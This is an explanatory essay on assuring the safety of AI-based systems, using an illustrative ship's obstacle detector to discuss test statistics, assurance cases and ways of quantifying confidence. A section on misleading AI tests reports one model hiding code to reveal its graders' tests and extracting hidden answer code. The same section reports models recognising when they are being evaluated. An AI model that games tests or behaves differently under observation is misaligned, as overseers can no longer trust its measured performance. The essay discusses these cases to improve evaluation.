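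Kalra and Paddock thought that a few million miles could demonstrate acceptable rates of injury, because injuries are much more common than deaths. This has held up better. According to Clubic's French news article *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, researchers funded by American car insurers found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over 50 million of Waymo's miles. It also says that Waymo still hasn't driven enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. Injuries and deaths may have different causes, so a low injury rate isn't enough to infer a low death rate. Similarly, a low rate of scraped buoys wouldn't be enough for the ship's owner to infer a low rate of collisions in fog.

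### What the team already knows

These calculations assume that the record of use is the only evidence. In a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes Strigini's view that Kalra and Paddock are right if that assumption holds. But a team usually knows something about a system before the first trial.

An assessor can take this into account with Bayesian statistics, starting with a "prior", a probability for each possible failure rate, and updating it as results come in. But nobody really has a probability for every possible failure rate. If the assessor picks a convenient curve for the prior, it will contain assumptions that nobody has justified, and when failures are rare, those assumptions can determine the result.

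Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial description of the assessor's prior beliefs. In the version in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019), the assessor provides a statement such as "we are 90% confident that the system meets its design target" and the lowest plausible failure rate. Many priors fit this description, and the method uses the one that leaves the assessor least confident after the tests.

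Suppose the ship's team is 90% confident that the miss rate is no worse than 1 in 10,000, and wants to be 95% confident that it is below 1 in 1,000. These figures are illustrative. As long as no misses occur, the least favourable prior puts the 90% exactly at 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000, since a ship that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest kind to expose. The calculation then goes as follows:

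1. Confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. The trials have to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1.
2. An encounter without a miss has a probability of 0.9999 on the good ship and 0.999 on the bad one. Each such encounter therefore multiplies the odds by about 1.0009.
3. About 830 of these multiply the odds by 2.1.

So the team needs about 830 encounters instead of 3,000. If it starts with only 10% confidence, the odds have to grow 171-fold, which takes about 5,700 encounters. Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for cars. With 90% prior confidence that the cars are 100 times as safe as human drivers, they need 69 million miles without a death instead of the 275 million, but with 10% confidence they need 476 million.

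The method can also be much stricter than the alternatives when failures occur, requiring 10 to 20 times as many miles in an example with 43 deaths. No amount of driving without failures can justify a claim that the system is safer than its original design target, because the assessor gave no reason to believe that it is.

The calculation can also include doubts about whether the tests are independent, sometimes with odd results. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that, in its model of self-driving cars, seeing some failures can allow confidence to keep growing towards certainty. This is plausibly because a record with no failures might come from tests that all resemble each other, whereas scattered failures show that the tests vary.

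The result depends on where the 90% comes from. If the team is confident because earlier trials went well, counting those trials again uses the same evidence twice. If the figure is only the chief engineer's hunch, the calculated number of encounters will look more precise than it is. Zhao and colleagues admit that nobody has found a way to justify prior beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from self-driving cars. They suggest relying on simple safety subsystems without machine learning, which engineers can verify by ordinary methods.

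### Relying less on the model

Bloomfield and Rushby start from the same idea. For conventional critical software, they say, confidence comes mainly from understanding the design. If careful examination has made an assessor 95% sure that a system contains no faults, then n hours without a failure make another 10n hours without one likely. A system that has to run for 100,000 hours in its first year would need only 10,000 hours of testing. Experience from that year could then support a claim about the next, as long as conditions stay the same. (Gathering evidence in use raises problems of its own.)

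They accept that early users bear more risk under this scheme, but consider it ethical because the risk is tolerable at every stage. Kayakers who meet the ship in its first season face the most uncertainty, and the owner should at least tell them so.

The tenfold gain isn't available for a neural network, because nobody understands its workings well enough to be 95% sure that it has no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend placing as little trust as possible in the AI component and surrounding it with other protection:

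- **Guards.** A simpler system checks the AI component while it runs and overrides it if necessary.
- **Diversity.** Two or more components do the same job in different ways, so that they are less likely to fail together.
- **Defence in depth.** Further layers of protection limit the harm if the earlier ones fail.
- **Narrow operating conditions.** The team divides the conditions into small regions and makes a separate, more limited claim for each.

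They contrast this with trying to make the AI component trustworthy through better training and testing. They see the two approaches as ends of a spectrum and expect most systems to need some of both, because a guard often has to perceive the world too. For example, a guard for a self-driving car has to locate other vehicles, which may take another neural network.

On the ship, the order to slow down in fog avoids much of this problem. Whoever enforces it has to know how far the crew can see, but doesn't have to recognise a kayak. The team can check a visibility sensor against markers at known distances hundreds of times in a week, which is far easier than arranging thousands of encounters with boats.

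A second detector adds less protection than it might seem to, because the same conditions can make both detectors fail. Suppose a second camera system has the same illustrative miss rates as the first, 40% in fog and 20.5% overall. If their failures were independent, both would miss the same boat 4.2% of the time. But the ship meets half its boats in fog, where both would miss the same boat 16% of the time even if their errors there were unrelated, so the overall figure is about 8%. This is nearly twice the estimate that ignores the weather, and it would be higher if the two systems had learned from the same images. Radar would differ more from the camera, although plastic kayaks reflect it poorly.

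Some AI researchers hope for more direct guarantees, such as mathematical proofs that a system is safe, but Bloomfield and Rushby call these proposals speculative. Their own approach is also weaker where the harm is hard to define, because a guard needs a rule for recognising trouble. Such a rule is much easier to write for speed in fog than for bad advice from a chatbot.

### Matching the effort to the risk

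Not every claim on the ship needs this much evidence. Rueß and Burton write that confidence in an AI function should be proportionate to the system's overall risk. They suggest making the team as confident as reasonably possible, by analogy with the British rule that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable.

Older industries have formal ways of deciding how much effort a system needs. ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in car electronics, grades each hazardous event by its severity, how often people are exposed to the situation and whether somebody could still control it. As Salako and Muhammad explain, the grade determines how rigorous the development and assurance must be and how independent the assessors must be.

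None of the three ratings measures ignorance, so the ship's team would also consider the strength of its knowledge, as in these illustrative examples:

| Claim | If it is false | Knowledge now | Evidence that might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera uses less than 50 watts | A fuse blows | Strong | The maker's data sheet |
| False alarms delay the ship by less than ten minutes a week | A small fine for lateness | Weak | One month of the ship's log |
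| The ship can stop within 300 metres at harbour speed | Somebody could die | Strong | The usual stopping trial and its certificate |
| The crew notice small boats in fog | Somebody could die | Weak | Trials that outsiders design and watch, plus the order to slow down |

The last two claims have equally serious consequences but need very different amounts of new work. Assessors would still check the stopping trial more carefully than the data sheet, because old knowledge can be wrong too.

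Higher stakes also call for different kinds of evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a rough scale on which weak assurance supports failure rates of about 1 in 1,000, modest assurance 1 in a million and strong assurance 1 in a billion. For dangers to humanity as a whole, they think 1 in a trillion might be appropriate, though they describe all these levels as speculative. By the rule of three, each step requires 1,000 times as many trials without a failure, so testing soon becomes impractical. At modest levels, they would combine statistical testing and experience in use with some analysis of the design. At higher levels, the analysis becomes the main evidence. Where it is infeasible, as it often is for AI, guards and other architectural features must replace it.

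Testing is demanding even at the bottom of the scale. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the trials must randomly sample real use, take place in a realistic environment, and have a correct way of telling success from failure. AI tests have recently had trouble with all three requirements.

### When an AI test misleads

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR gives models software tasks and estimates each model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

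GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. On some tasks it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would be used to mark its work. On another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
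|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement. Leaving out the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative.

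How to score cheating on a test depends on the claim being tested. Cheating is a failure if the claim is that customers can rely on the model's work. But if the claim is that the model lacks the ability to do something dangerous, counting a successful trick as a failure could make the model look safer than it is. The team should therefore decide how to score cheating before the test, and publish the other results as well. Cheating is also evidence that the model might break other rules.

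METR still concluded that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals. It relied on the general trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. This is reasonable, but a trend is least useful for detecting a model that departs from it. OpenAI also had to review and approve the post under a confidentiality agreement. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

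A model may also recognise that it is in a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, reported that a model's awareness of being tested rose during an experimental training run. METR likewise saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment.

This undermines the statistics at the start. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, 3,000 clean trials bound only its failure rate in tests, and another million would only tighten that bound. Test awareness removes the main reason to assume that the model would behave the same elsewhere, though it doesn't prove that it would behave worse. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed far less bad behaviour, since they might have learned to hide it. Because tests before release can't settle the matter, METR proposes deeper access to the developer's internal systems.

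The ship's detection model only picks out shapes in pictures, so it would not behave differently because it was being observed. The crew could, so the team could compare the trial with a month of ordinary recordings from the bridge. If officers silence the alarm only when no observer is aboard, the recordings are the better evidence.

### When to stop

A team can always run another test, so it needs a rule for stopping. One rule is to stop when the next test would cost more than its result could possibly be worth.

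As an illustration, suppose the owner thinks there is a 20% chance that the ship's new alarm is unsafe. By using it, the owner will gain $1 million if it is safe and lose $5 million if it isn't. Without further evidence, using the alarm is worth 0.8 × $1 million − 0.2 × $5 million = −$0.2 million on average. Not using it is worth zero, so the owner should leave it off.

A perfect test would show that the alarm is safe eight times in ten, and the owner would then use the alarm and gain $1 million. Otherwise the owner would leave it off and lose nothing. The average gain is $0.8 million, compared with zero without the test, so the owner should pay up to $0.8 million for the test.

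The 20% is itself a guess. If the chance that the alarm is unsafe could be anywhere from 5% to 40%, the value of the test changes too:

| Chance that the alarm is unsafe | Use it without a test | Decide after a perfect test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.70 million | $0.95 million | $0.25 million |
| 16.7% | $0 | $0.83 million | $0.83 million |
| 20% | −$0.20 million | $0.80 million | $0.80 million |
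| 40% | −$1.40 million | $0.60 million | $0.60 million |

The value is highest at a chance of one in six, where, without a test, using the alarm and leaving it off are equally good. At 5% the owner would use the alarm anyway, so the test helps only in the rare case where it reveals a danger. The owner can reach some conclusions without settling on one probability. A perfect test that costs $200,000 is worth buying anywhere in the range, and one that costs $900,000 is never worth buying. For one that costs $500,000, it would help to narrow the range first.

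Real tests are sometimes wrong. Keep the original 20% chance that the alarm is unsafe, and suppose a test fails 90% of unsafe alarms but also 10% of safe ones. There is then a 72% chance that the alarm is safe and passes, and a 2% chance that it is unsafe and passes. The test is worth 0.72 × $1 million − 0.02 × $5 million = $0.62 million. If it caught only half of the unsafe alarms, it would be worth $0.22 million. If it caught fewer than 28% of them, it would be worth nothing, because even a pass wouldn't justify using the alarm. A test that a model can recognise or cheat on may be worthless in this way, even if it looks thorough.

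If the alarm passes the better test, the chance that it is unsafe falls from 20% to 2 in 74, or 2.7%, and the most any further test could be worth falls to 0.027 × $5 million, about $135,000. The owner should stop testing if the next test would cost more than that, including the cost of delay. But if the starting chance could have been anywhere from 5% to 40%, the limit is between about $29,000 and $345,000. Spending $20,000 to watch the crew for a week would still be worth considering if it came close to settling whether the alarm is safe, but a $400,000 sea trial would not be worth it.

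## Building the argument and judging confidence in it

The ship's team now has image tests, records of how crews behave and an order to slow down in fog. None of these is enough on its own to show a port authority whether the ship will endanger kayakers. The team has to write down how they support the claim that it won't, so that other people can check the reasoning.

### How a case fits together

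An assurance case is a tree of claims with evidence at the bottom. On the illustrative ship, one branch might look like this:

- **Top claim:** In fog, the ship keeps at least 50 metres away from small boats.
- **First subclaim:** In fog, the ship can always stop at least 50 metres short of the furthest point the officer can see.
- **Second subclaim:** The officer notices any small boat she can see ahead and stops the ship at once.
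- **Side claim:** Small boats get close to the ship only from ahead.

Stopping trials and speed logs are evidence for the first subclaim, and crew trials are evidence for the second. The side claim is meant to justify the step from the two subclaims to the top claim, but it is false because a kayaker can paddle up from the side. The team could easily have missed this if it had not written the side claim down.

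In many assurance cases the steps are inductive, meaning the subclaims strongly support the claim above them but don't guarantee it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, want steps to be deductive wherever possible, so that the claim above must be true if the subclaims and the side claim are true. Any doubt about a step must then be stated as doubt about a particular claim, and somebody can ask for evidence for that claim. While the design is unfinished, the team can add a side claim such as "something missing here", whose lack of evidence reminds everyone of the gap.

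The framework permits only five kinds of step. The examples are again illustrative.

| Step | What it does | On the ship | A side claim it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence incorporation | Connects a claim directly to evidence | The test report supports "the model found 60 of 100 obstacles in the foggy images" | The report covers every image in the test |
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim specific and measurable | "The ship is safe for kayakers" becomes "the ship keeps at least 50 metres away from small boats" | A ship 50 metres away can't swamp a kayak |
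| Substitution | Replaces a claim with an equivalent or a proxy | "The model finds 60% of boats in harbour fog" becomes "the model found 60% of obstacles in the foggy images" | The images resemble the harbour |
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts | A claim about all voyages becomes one about day and one about night | Every voyage at dusk counts as one or the other |
| Calculation | Works out one value from others | The model misses 40% of boats and the crew miss 10% of those, so 4% go unnoticed | The crew's 10% comes from fog and not from clear weather |

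(By December 2025 there was a sixth, for a defeater that exactly negates a claim, according to Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*.)

Evidence incorporation and substitution are separate steps to avoid confusing what a test found with what the result means. Hardly anyone would dispute that the model found 60 of 100 obstacles, but the claim that it finds 60% of boats in the harbour is easier to dispute.

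### Weighing evidence and looking for defeaters

Useful evidence fits the claim and would also be unlikely if the claim were false. Bloomfield and Rushby describe several ways to measure this. One, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, compares the probability of seeing the evidence e if the claim c is true with the probability of seeing it if c is false:

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) ÷ (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

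The result is positive for strong evidence, near zero for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim.

Two pieces of evidence might support the claim that the crew stay alert in fog. The first is that they all passed a written exam on keeping a lookout. If an alert crew would pass 95% of the time and a complacent one 90%, the measure is 0.05 ÷ 1.85, or about 0.03. The second is that they noticed every boat in 30 foggy encounters. Using the earlier illustrative figures, an alert crew would do this 29% of the time and a complacent one about once in 19,000 attempts, so the measure is almost 1.

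If a team was already 90% sure of its crew and became 90.5% sure after the exam, a reader who saw only the second figure in a report might think the exam was the source of that confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually recommend calculating such numbers. They think it is enough to ask the question and answer "low", "medium" or "high".

The same question helps to find defeaters. An undercutting defeater is a reason the evidence is too weak or too loosely connected to the claim, such as all the foggy images coming from one morning. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a recording of the ship passing 20 metres from a kayak in fog.

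The team can answer a defeater by showing that it is mistaken, or by changing the ship or the argument. It can also accept a residual doubt if it has shown that the risk is negligible. Bloomfield and Rushby call a case indefeasible when no remaining credible doubt would change the conclusion. Because people who build a case naturally look for support, Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest asking a second team to write a countercase, which is an argument that the top claim is false. A countercase needs only one strong defeater to succeed.

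*Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording each defeater's rationale, underlying assumptions and potential impact. This matters most for the defeaters that a team dismisses, because reviewers will want to check why. Barrett and colleagues lacked some of this information when they applied Assurance 2.0 to a published safety case about the misuse of advanced AI for cyberattacks. One claim in the case was that monitoring would detect every novel attack within a day. The case included a defeater against the evidence for this claim, but no explanation of whether anyone would resolve it. To continue, they had to assume that the remaining doubt was minor and concerned only how quickly the monitoring would detect an attack. A reader who assumed that some attacks would escape detection would have reached a very different conclusion from the same safety case.

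### True, false or uncertain

A team also needs a way to express its confidence in a claim when the evidence is uneven. Hafver and colleagues propose giving a claim the value "true" or "false" only if strong knowledge supports that value, and "uncertain" otherwise.

The assessor starts with the leaves, the claims that have no further claims beneath them. Knowledge about a leaf is strong if it passes all four of these tests:

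- **Direction.** The evidence consistently points one way, and there is enough of it, from representative enough conditions, to make the conclusion reliable. Somebody has actively looked for counter-evidence and included it.
- **Interpretation.** The meaning of the evidence is clear and uncontroversial. Somebody has looked for biases and hidden assumptions that could change the conclusion.
- **Source.** The evidence comes from people whom the assessor trusts and who have no conflict of interest. Failing that, another trusted party without such a conflict has verified it.
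- **Method.** The investigators used recognised methods and applied them correctly. If the methods are new, qualified and independent experts have scrutinised them and found them appropriate.

Direction and interpretation concern what the evidence shows, while source and method concern whether to trust it. The tests adapt the four conditions for strong knowledge that help to rank risks, but drop the requirement that assumptions be "very reasonable". *Building Confidence* (Haugen, 2025), another DNV paper, gives a good reason for dropping it: what seems reasonable is a feeling that depends largely on what a person already believes.

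A leaf that fails these tests can still enter the argument as an assumption if somebody can reliably make the claim true, or detect when it stops being true and take countermeasures. For instance, the ship's team may not know how fast captains sail in fog, but the owner could fit a speed limiter. If nobody on the team can control the matter, the team can make the case conditional on someone else controlling it, provided that this is a reasonable demand. The team could reasonably ask a port to keep a channel dredged, but nobody can promise that kayakers will stay at home.

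If a leaf fails the control test too, the assessor marks it "uncertain" or splits it into smaller claims that may be easier to settle.

The values then move up the tree. Claims joined by "and" are true together if all of them are true, false if any is false, and otherwise uncertain. Claims joined by "or" are true if any is true, false if all are false, and otherwise uncertain. "Not" swaps true and false but leaves uncertain as it is. To these familiar rules Hafver and colleagues add one for a step that needs a justification. The conclusion takes the value of the subargument if the justification is true, and is otherwise uncertain:

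| Subargument | Justification true | Justification uncertain | Justification false |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| False | False | Uncertain | Uncertain |

An ordinary "and" would make the conclusion false whenever the justification is false (the last column), and also when the subargument is false and the justification is uncertain. This rule makes the conclusion uncertain in all four cells. For example, if the test images don't resemble the harbour, neither a good score nor a bad one shows how well the model will do there, so the conclusion should be uncertain.

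The "false" in the bottom row doesn't always follow, because a subclaim can be enough to establish a conclusion without being necessary for it. Suppose the team argues that the crew notice every small boat because the alarm sounds for every small boat. If the alarm misses some, the crew may still see them through the window, so the conclusion could still be true. Hafver and colleagues acknowledge Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier observation that a false subclaim doesn't generally make the conclusion false. A team that uses the rule should therefore check that each justification shows the subclaim to be necessary for the conclusion as well as sufficient.

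### The crack detector

Hafver and colleagues demonstrate the method on a tool that uses machine learning to find cracks in photographs. The top claim is that the tool detects cracks as well as an expert who inspects the structure in person, close up. They have no direct evidence for this, only a comparison between the tool and experts who looked at the same photographs, so they substitute the claim that the tool's hit rate on the test images is on par with the experts'. They justify the substitution on the grounds that experts' performance on images is representative of their performance in person.

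That justification needs support of its own, and the argument ends up with these leaves:

| Leaf | Reason for the value | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's hit rate on the test images is on par with the experts' | The results are clear and statistically valid, and the assessors trust the people and methods behind them | True |
| The test images have a similar distribution to images from real inspections | Hafver and colleagues suppose, for the example, that knowledge is strong | True |
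| The photographs cover at least the areas that an inspector would have examined up close | Somebody can control and check this | True, as an assumption |
| Defeater: experts might generally find more cracks in person than in images | The knowledge is too weak to settle it | Uncertain |

The justification holds only if the defeater is false. The defeater is uncertain, so the justification is uncertain too, and the rule makes the top claim uncertain despite the strong test results.

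The team needs a trial in which some experts examine a set of surfaces in person and others examine photographs of the same surfaces. Ideally, the cracks in those surfaces would already be known. More test images would not help, because the tool and the experts would both miss any crack too fine for the camera to capture, and so could still score the same however many photographs were added.

Suppose the surfaces have 200 cracks, and the tool and the experts with photographs each find 160. If the experts who inspect in person also find about 160, the defeater fails and the top claim becomes true. If they find 180, the defeater is correct and the justification is false. The rule then leaves the top claim uncertain, even though the tool found 80% of the cracks in the trial and the experts in person found 90%. To record this result, the team would have to redraw the argument to compare the tool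 directly with inspection in person, so it should plan from the start to run the tool on those surfaces. It would also want a claim about false alarms, since a tool could match any expert's hit rate by flagging nearly every photograph.

### Confidence as a number

Many researchers would rather calculate a degree of confidence, and one popular way is to use a Bayesian network. In this diagram, each node stands for something uncertain, and arrows show which nodes depend on which. Assessors supply probabilities for the starting nodes. For every other node, they fill in a table giving its probabilities for each combination of values of the nodes feeding into it. Software then calculates the probability that the top claim is true.

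Such a network can represent evidence that isn't independent. On the ship, one node could represent visibility, which could affect both the camera and the crew. But the probabilities are hard to find. A node with five yes-or-no inputs needs 2⁵ = 32 of them, and Bloomfield and Rushby think people can seldom supply full tables of this kind credibly.

Dempster–Shafer theory lets assessors leave some of their belief uncommitted. Assessors might put the probability that officers silence the alarm at 50% because the records are balanced or because there are no records. With balanced records, they could assign 0.5 to belief and 0.5 to disbelief. With no records, they assign 0 to both and leave 1 uncommitted.

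Combining opinions is harder. Dempster's original rule discards contradictory combinations and scales up whatever remains. In a standard counterexample, adapted here to the ship, one lookout is 99% sure that an object is a buoy and another is 99% sure that it is a kayak, and each gives the remaining 1% to a log. They agree only on the log, so the rule concludes with certainty that the object is a log. Researchers have proposed many alternative rules, which Bloomfield and Rushby take as a sign that the details remain unsettled. Work on such theories continues in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, where Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) use subjective logic, a related calculus of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, because the usual notations for assurance cases provide no way to derive confidence.

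The three-valued rule has a numerical version too. If A is the subargument, B the justification and C the conclusion, Hafver and colleagues write:

P(C) = P(A)P(B) + 0.5(1 − P(B))

The 0.5 represents complete ignorance about C when the justification fails. With P(A) = 0.95 and P(B) = 0.6, the result is 0.57 + 0.20 = 0.77. Other methods would treat the same inputs differently:

| What happens to the 40% chance that the justification fails | Result |
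|---|---|
| It all counts as doubt, as when Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by confidence in a side claim | 57% |
| Half of it counts as confidence, as in the formula from Hafver and colleagues | 77% |
| It stays uncommitted, as in Dempster–Shafer theory | Belief 57%, disbelief 3%, uncommitted 40% |
| The claim has no number, as in three-valued logic | Uncertain |

Hafver and colleagues warn against using their formula, because a probability may suggest more precision than the knowledge supports. A manager who saw 77% would probably not guess that 20 of the 77 points represent ignorance. Nor could the manager tell from the figure what kind of problem the team has. A second team with a perfect justification and P(A) = 0.77 would also get 77%, but it would need better test results, whereas the first team needs to find out whether its tests are relevant.

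They do accept that the formula could show which uncertainties matter. Raising P(B) from 0.6 to 0.9 would lift the result from 77% to 90.5%, while making the subargument certain would lift it only to 80%. The team should therefore work on the justification first, and that would still be true if P(B) were really 0.5 or 0.7.

### Graydon and Holloway's objections

The best-known critique of such calculations is *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), a report by two NASA researchers, who followed it with a journal article in 2017. They examined 12 techniques, of which five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or its relatives, and one used weighted averages. They made slight changes to the proposers' own examples and got implausible results from nine of the techniques. They couldn't test the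 other three this way, because two had no reproducible worked example and the third had an example that didn't suit the exercise.

In one counterexample, an argument covers 21 hazards. The technique, which uses Dempster–Shafer theory, rates how sufficient the support for safety is:

| Version of the argument | Sufficiency of the safety claim |
|---|---|
| Reasonable evidence for all 21 hazards | 0.801 |
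| The evidence for one hazard collapses | 0.765 |
| The same collapse, but with 19 of the other hazards described as a single hazard | 0.079 |

Losing the evidence for one hazard barely changes the result, because the other 20 outweigh it. But describing the hazards differently cuts the result by nine-tenths, even when the system and evidence stay the same.

Another technique, based on a Bayesian network, includes the assessor's confidence that the list of hazards is complete. When Graydon and Holloway cut that confidence from 99.9% to 0.1%, so that the assessor thought the list was almost certainly incomplete, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

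Graydon and Holloway also found little evidence that the techniques work. Most proposers offered a single example with a plausible answer. One pair ran an experiment with 31 master's students, and the technique's answers differed from the students' by about as much as the students' own answers varied when they repeated a question. But the pair used the same experiment to set the technique's parameters and to test it, and the students may have been wrong. Graydon and Holloway argue that proposers have to show that a technique gives trustworthy results before anyone relies on it to put a critical system into service. They don't claim that the underlying probability theory is mistaken.

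Bloomfield and Rushby replied in December 2025 that most of the problems come from using one calculation to judge both whether an argument is sound and how strong it is. They would check the logic and the defeaters first. If the evidence about a hazard had failed, the argument would be unsound, and the team would have to repair the argument before calculating its strength.

They then choose a formula according to why a claim has several subclaims:

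- **Independent support for the same claim.** They multiply the doubts. If testing alone gives 95% confidence and analysis of the software gives 90%, the combined doubt is 5% × 10% = 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5%.
- **Separate parts of the problem.** They take a weighted average. If three groups of hazards carry 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, and confidence in them is 90%, 95% and 80%, the result is 90.5%.
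- **Stages that must all succeed.** They multiply the confidences.

In each case they also multiply by confidence in the side claim. For example, if the side claim is that the hazard list is complete, and confidence in it falls to almost nothing, then confidence in the system also falls to almost nothing. They used to multiply confidences at every step but no longer recommend it, because large arguments always ended up with low confidence. Twenty subclaims at 95% each would give 36%.

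The reply deals with the extreme examples, but it still relies heavily on the people who check the logic. If 20 subclaims are at 95% and one that reviewers generously accepted as true is at 60%, their equally weighted average is 93.3%, which looks fine. Bloomfield and Rushby say that looking at the numbers would expose weakly true subclaims, but the reader would have to examine all 21 figures, not just the average. They support the new method with derivations and worked examples, which are not yet the kind of evidence that Graydon and Holloway asked for.

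Their case for using numbers at all is stronger. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, people read the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the failure. They admit that numbers have also done harm. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on risk estimates that understated engineers' fears about the shuttle's seals in the cold. Rough numbers seem most useful for comparing ways to spend effort, as in the 0.6 and 0.9 calculation, and least useful as a pass mark.

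Practitioners may not want these methods. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) note in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* that little is known about how people use them in practice, and Bloomfield and Rushby report that the participants doubted whether a nuanced judgement could be "reduced to a number". *Certus* (2025) describes a language for combining confidence expressed in words, with rules such as "if this evidence is medium, the claim is medium". A thesis on the language, *Confidence in dynamic assurance cases*, evaluates it through several analyses and a case study.

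### How the three-valued method holds up

The three-valued method handles Graydon and Holloway's examples well. If the knowledge about one of 21 hazards is too weak, the claim that all the hazards are under control is uncertain, even if the results for the other 20 are good. The claim is still uncertain if 19 of those 20 are described as a single hazard. If nobody trusts the list of hazards, the justification fails and the top claim is also uncertain.

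The drawback is that the method will often give the answer "uncertain". Suppose a case has 50 leaves that must all be true, and each independently has a 98% chance of passing as strong. The chance that all of them pass is only 36%. A case with one small gap gets the same "uncertain" result as a case with 30 large ones, so the owner can't tell which ship is nearly ready.

Hafver and colleagues say that nobody should accept an argument with uncertainties left in it, and that finding one should prompt the team to refine the argument. They write that any uncertain claim or defeater makes the top claim uncertain, but their own rules are slightly less strict. Under those rules, a claim that rests on "radar or camera" is true if the radar part is true, even if the camera part is uncertain. The team can also make the claim more modest. They may never be able to support "The crew notice every small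 boat in fog", but they might be able to support "the crew miss fewer than 1 small boat in 10 in fog". Bloomfield and Rushby recommend putting probabilities inside claims in this way, where evidence can support or refute them. They also have a category for residual doubts, which is more practical than refining the argument again when the remaining uncertainty is trivial.

A larger problem is that "strong" is still a judgement. The four tests use phrases such as "large enough" and "best practices", and one assessor can change the verdict on the whole ship by changing a single leaf from true to uncertain. Haugen writes that no universal threshold determines when a person will accept a claim, and he warns against forcing assessors into predefined categories. The three values are arguably such categories. He also points out that a standard for AI may not reflect established practice, because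 there may not be any. The method test is therefore hard to apply to the AI systems that need it.

Teams could use the control test as a loophole. A team that can't show that officers leave the alarm on might call this an assumption and promise to check the logs. That promise is useful only if a named person reads the logs and can stop the ship. A team that requires another party to control an assumption should also check that the party has agreed to do so. McGeorge and Glomsrud's team did this for the autonomous ferry by matching assumptions with guarantees.

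Hafver and colleagues say they had not tested or validated the method on real cases. McGeorge and Glomsrud mention it in their paper on the ferry, but only as one way to carry confidence through an argument. Nobody appears to have published a trial of the method since.

Graydon and Holloway suggest three kinds of study for techniques that produce numbers, and all three would suit this technique. Researchers could check whether different assessors reach the same result from the same argument, whether different but acceptable arguments for the same system give similar results, and whether systems with better results have fewer accidents. The last study would take years and need access to confidential cases. For the first, researchers could give ten assessors the full file on the crack detector, keep them apart, and count how many mark each leaf as true, which would take about a week.

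## Deciding whether to proceed

A finished assurance case may show that the ship's crew miss fewer than 1 small boat in 10 in fog, but not whether that is good enough. The size of a risk depends on facts about boats, cameras and crews, and on how well people know those facts. Whether the risk is acceptable also depends on who would get hurt, who would gain and what those people think is fair.

People can agree on the size of a risk and still disagree about whether it is acceptable. Suppose a ship's owner and a kayaker both believe that the ship will hit a small boat about once in a century. The owner weighs that risk against the income from 100,000 voyages, while the kayaker gets nothing from them.

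### Who may call a risk acceptable

Engineers know more than other people about how often a camera fails, but not about how much danger a kayaker should bear so that cargo arrives on time. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), made this distinction for nuclear power. According to its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), HSE examined the safeguards at power stations and left Parliament to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the risks. HSE thinks risk assessments should inform decisions but not dictate them.

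Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, compare nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. In all four, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, and companies must show that they meet it. AI developers mostly set their own limits. This has begun to change in Europe, where providers of general-purpose models have had legal duties since August 2025 and faced possible fines since August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

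The public sometimes wants more protection than the statistics seem to justify. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began to license companies that run such activities, although few people had died doing them before. HSE explains that society expects a very high standard of care from anyone who takes young people on adventures. But HSE also warns regulators against reacting to every public alarm, because some concerns soon pass.

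Experts make value judgements while estimating, so the two questions are not completely separate. If they average the danger from the ship over everyone in the town, it looks tiny, but if they average it over the people who kayak in the harbour, it may be hundreds of times larger. The kayakers should therefore have a say before the estimate is final.

For the ship, the maritime authorities set the legal limits, and the owner decides within them whether to sail. The assurance team reports how large the risk is and how strong the knowledge behind that estimate is, but it shouldn't also approve the voyage.

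### Limits on the danger to one person

One rule sets a maximum risk, whatever the benefits. HSE suggests a limit on the chance of death per year of 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society", and 1 in 1,000 for workers. It regards a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, people may tolerate the risk for its benefits, as long as those responsible keep reducing it where reasonably practicable.

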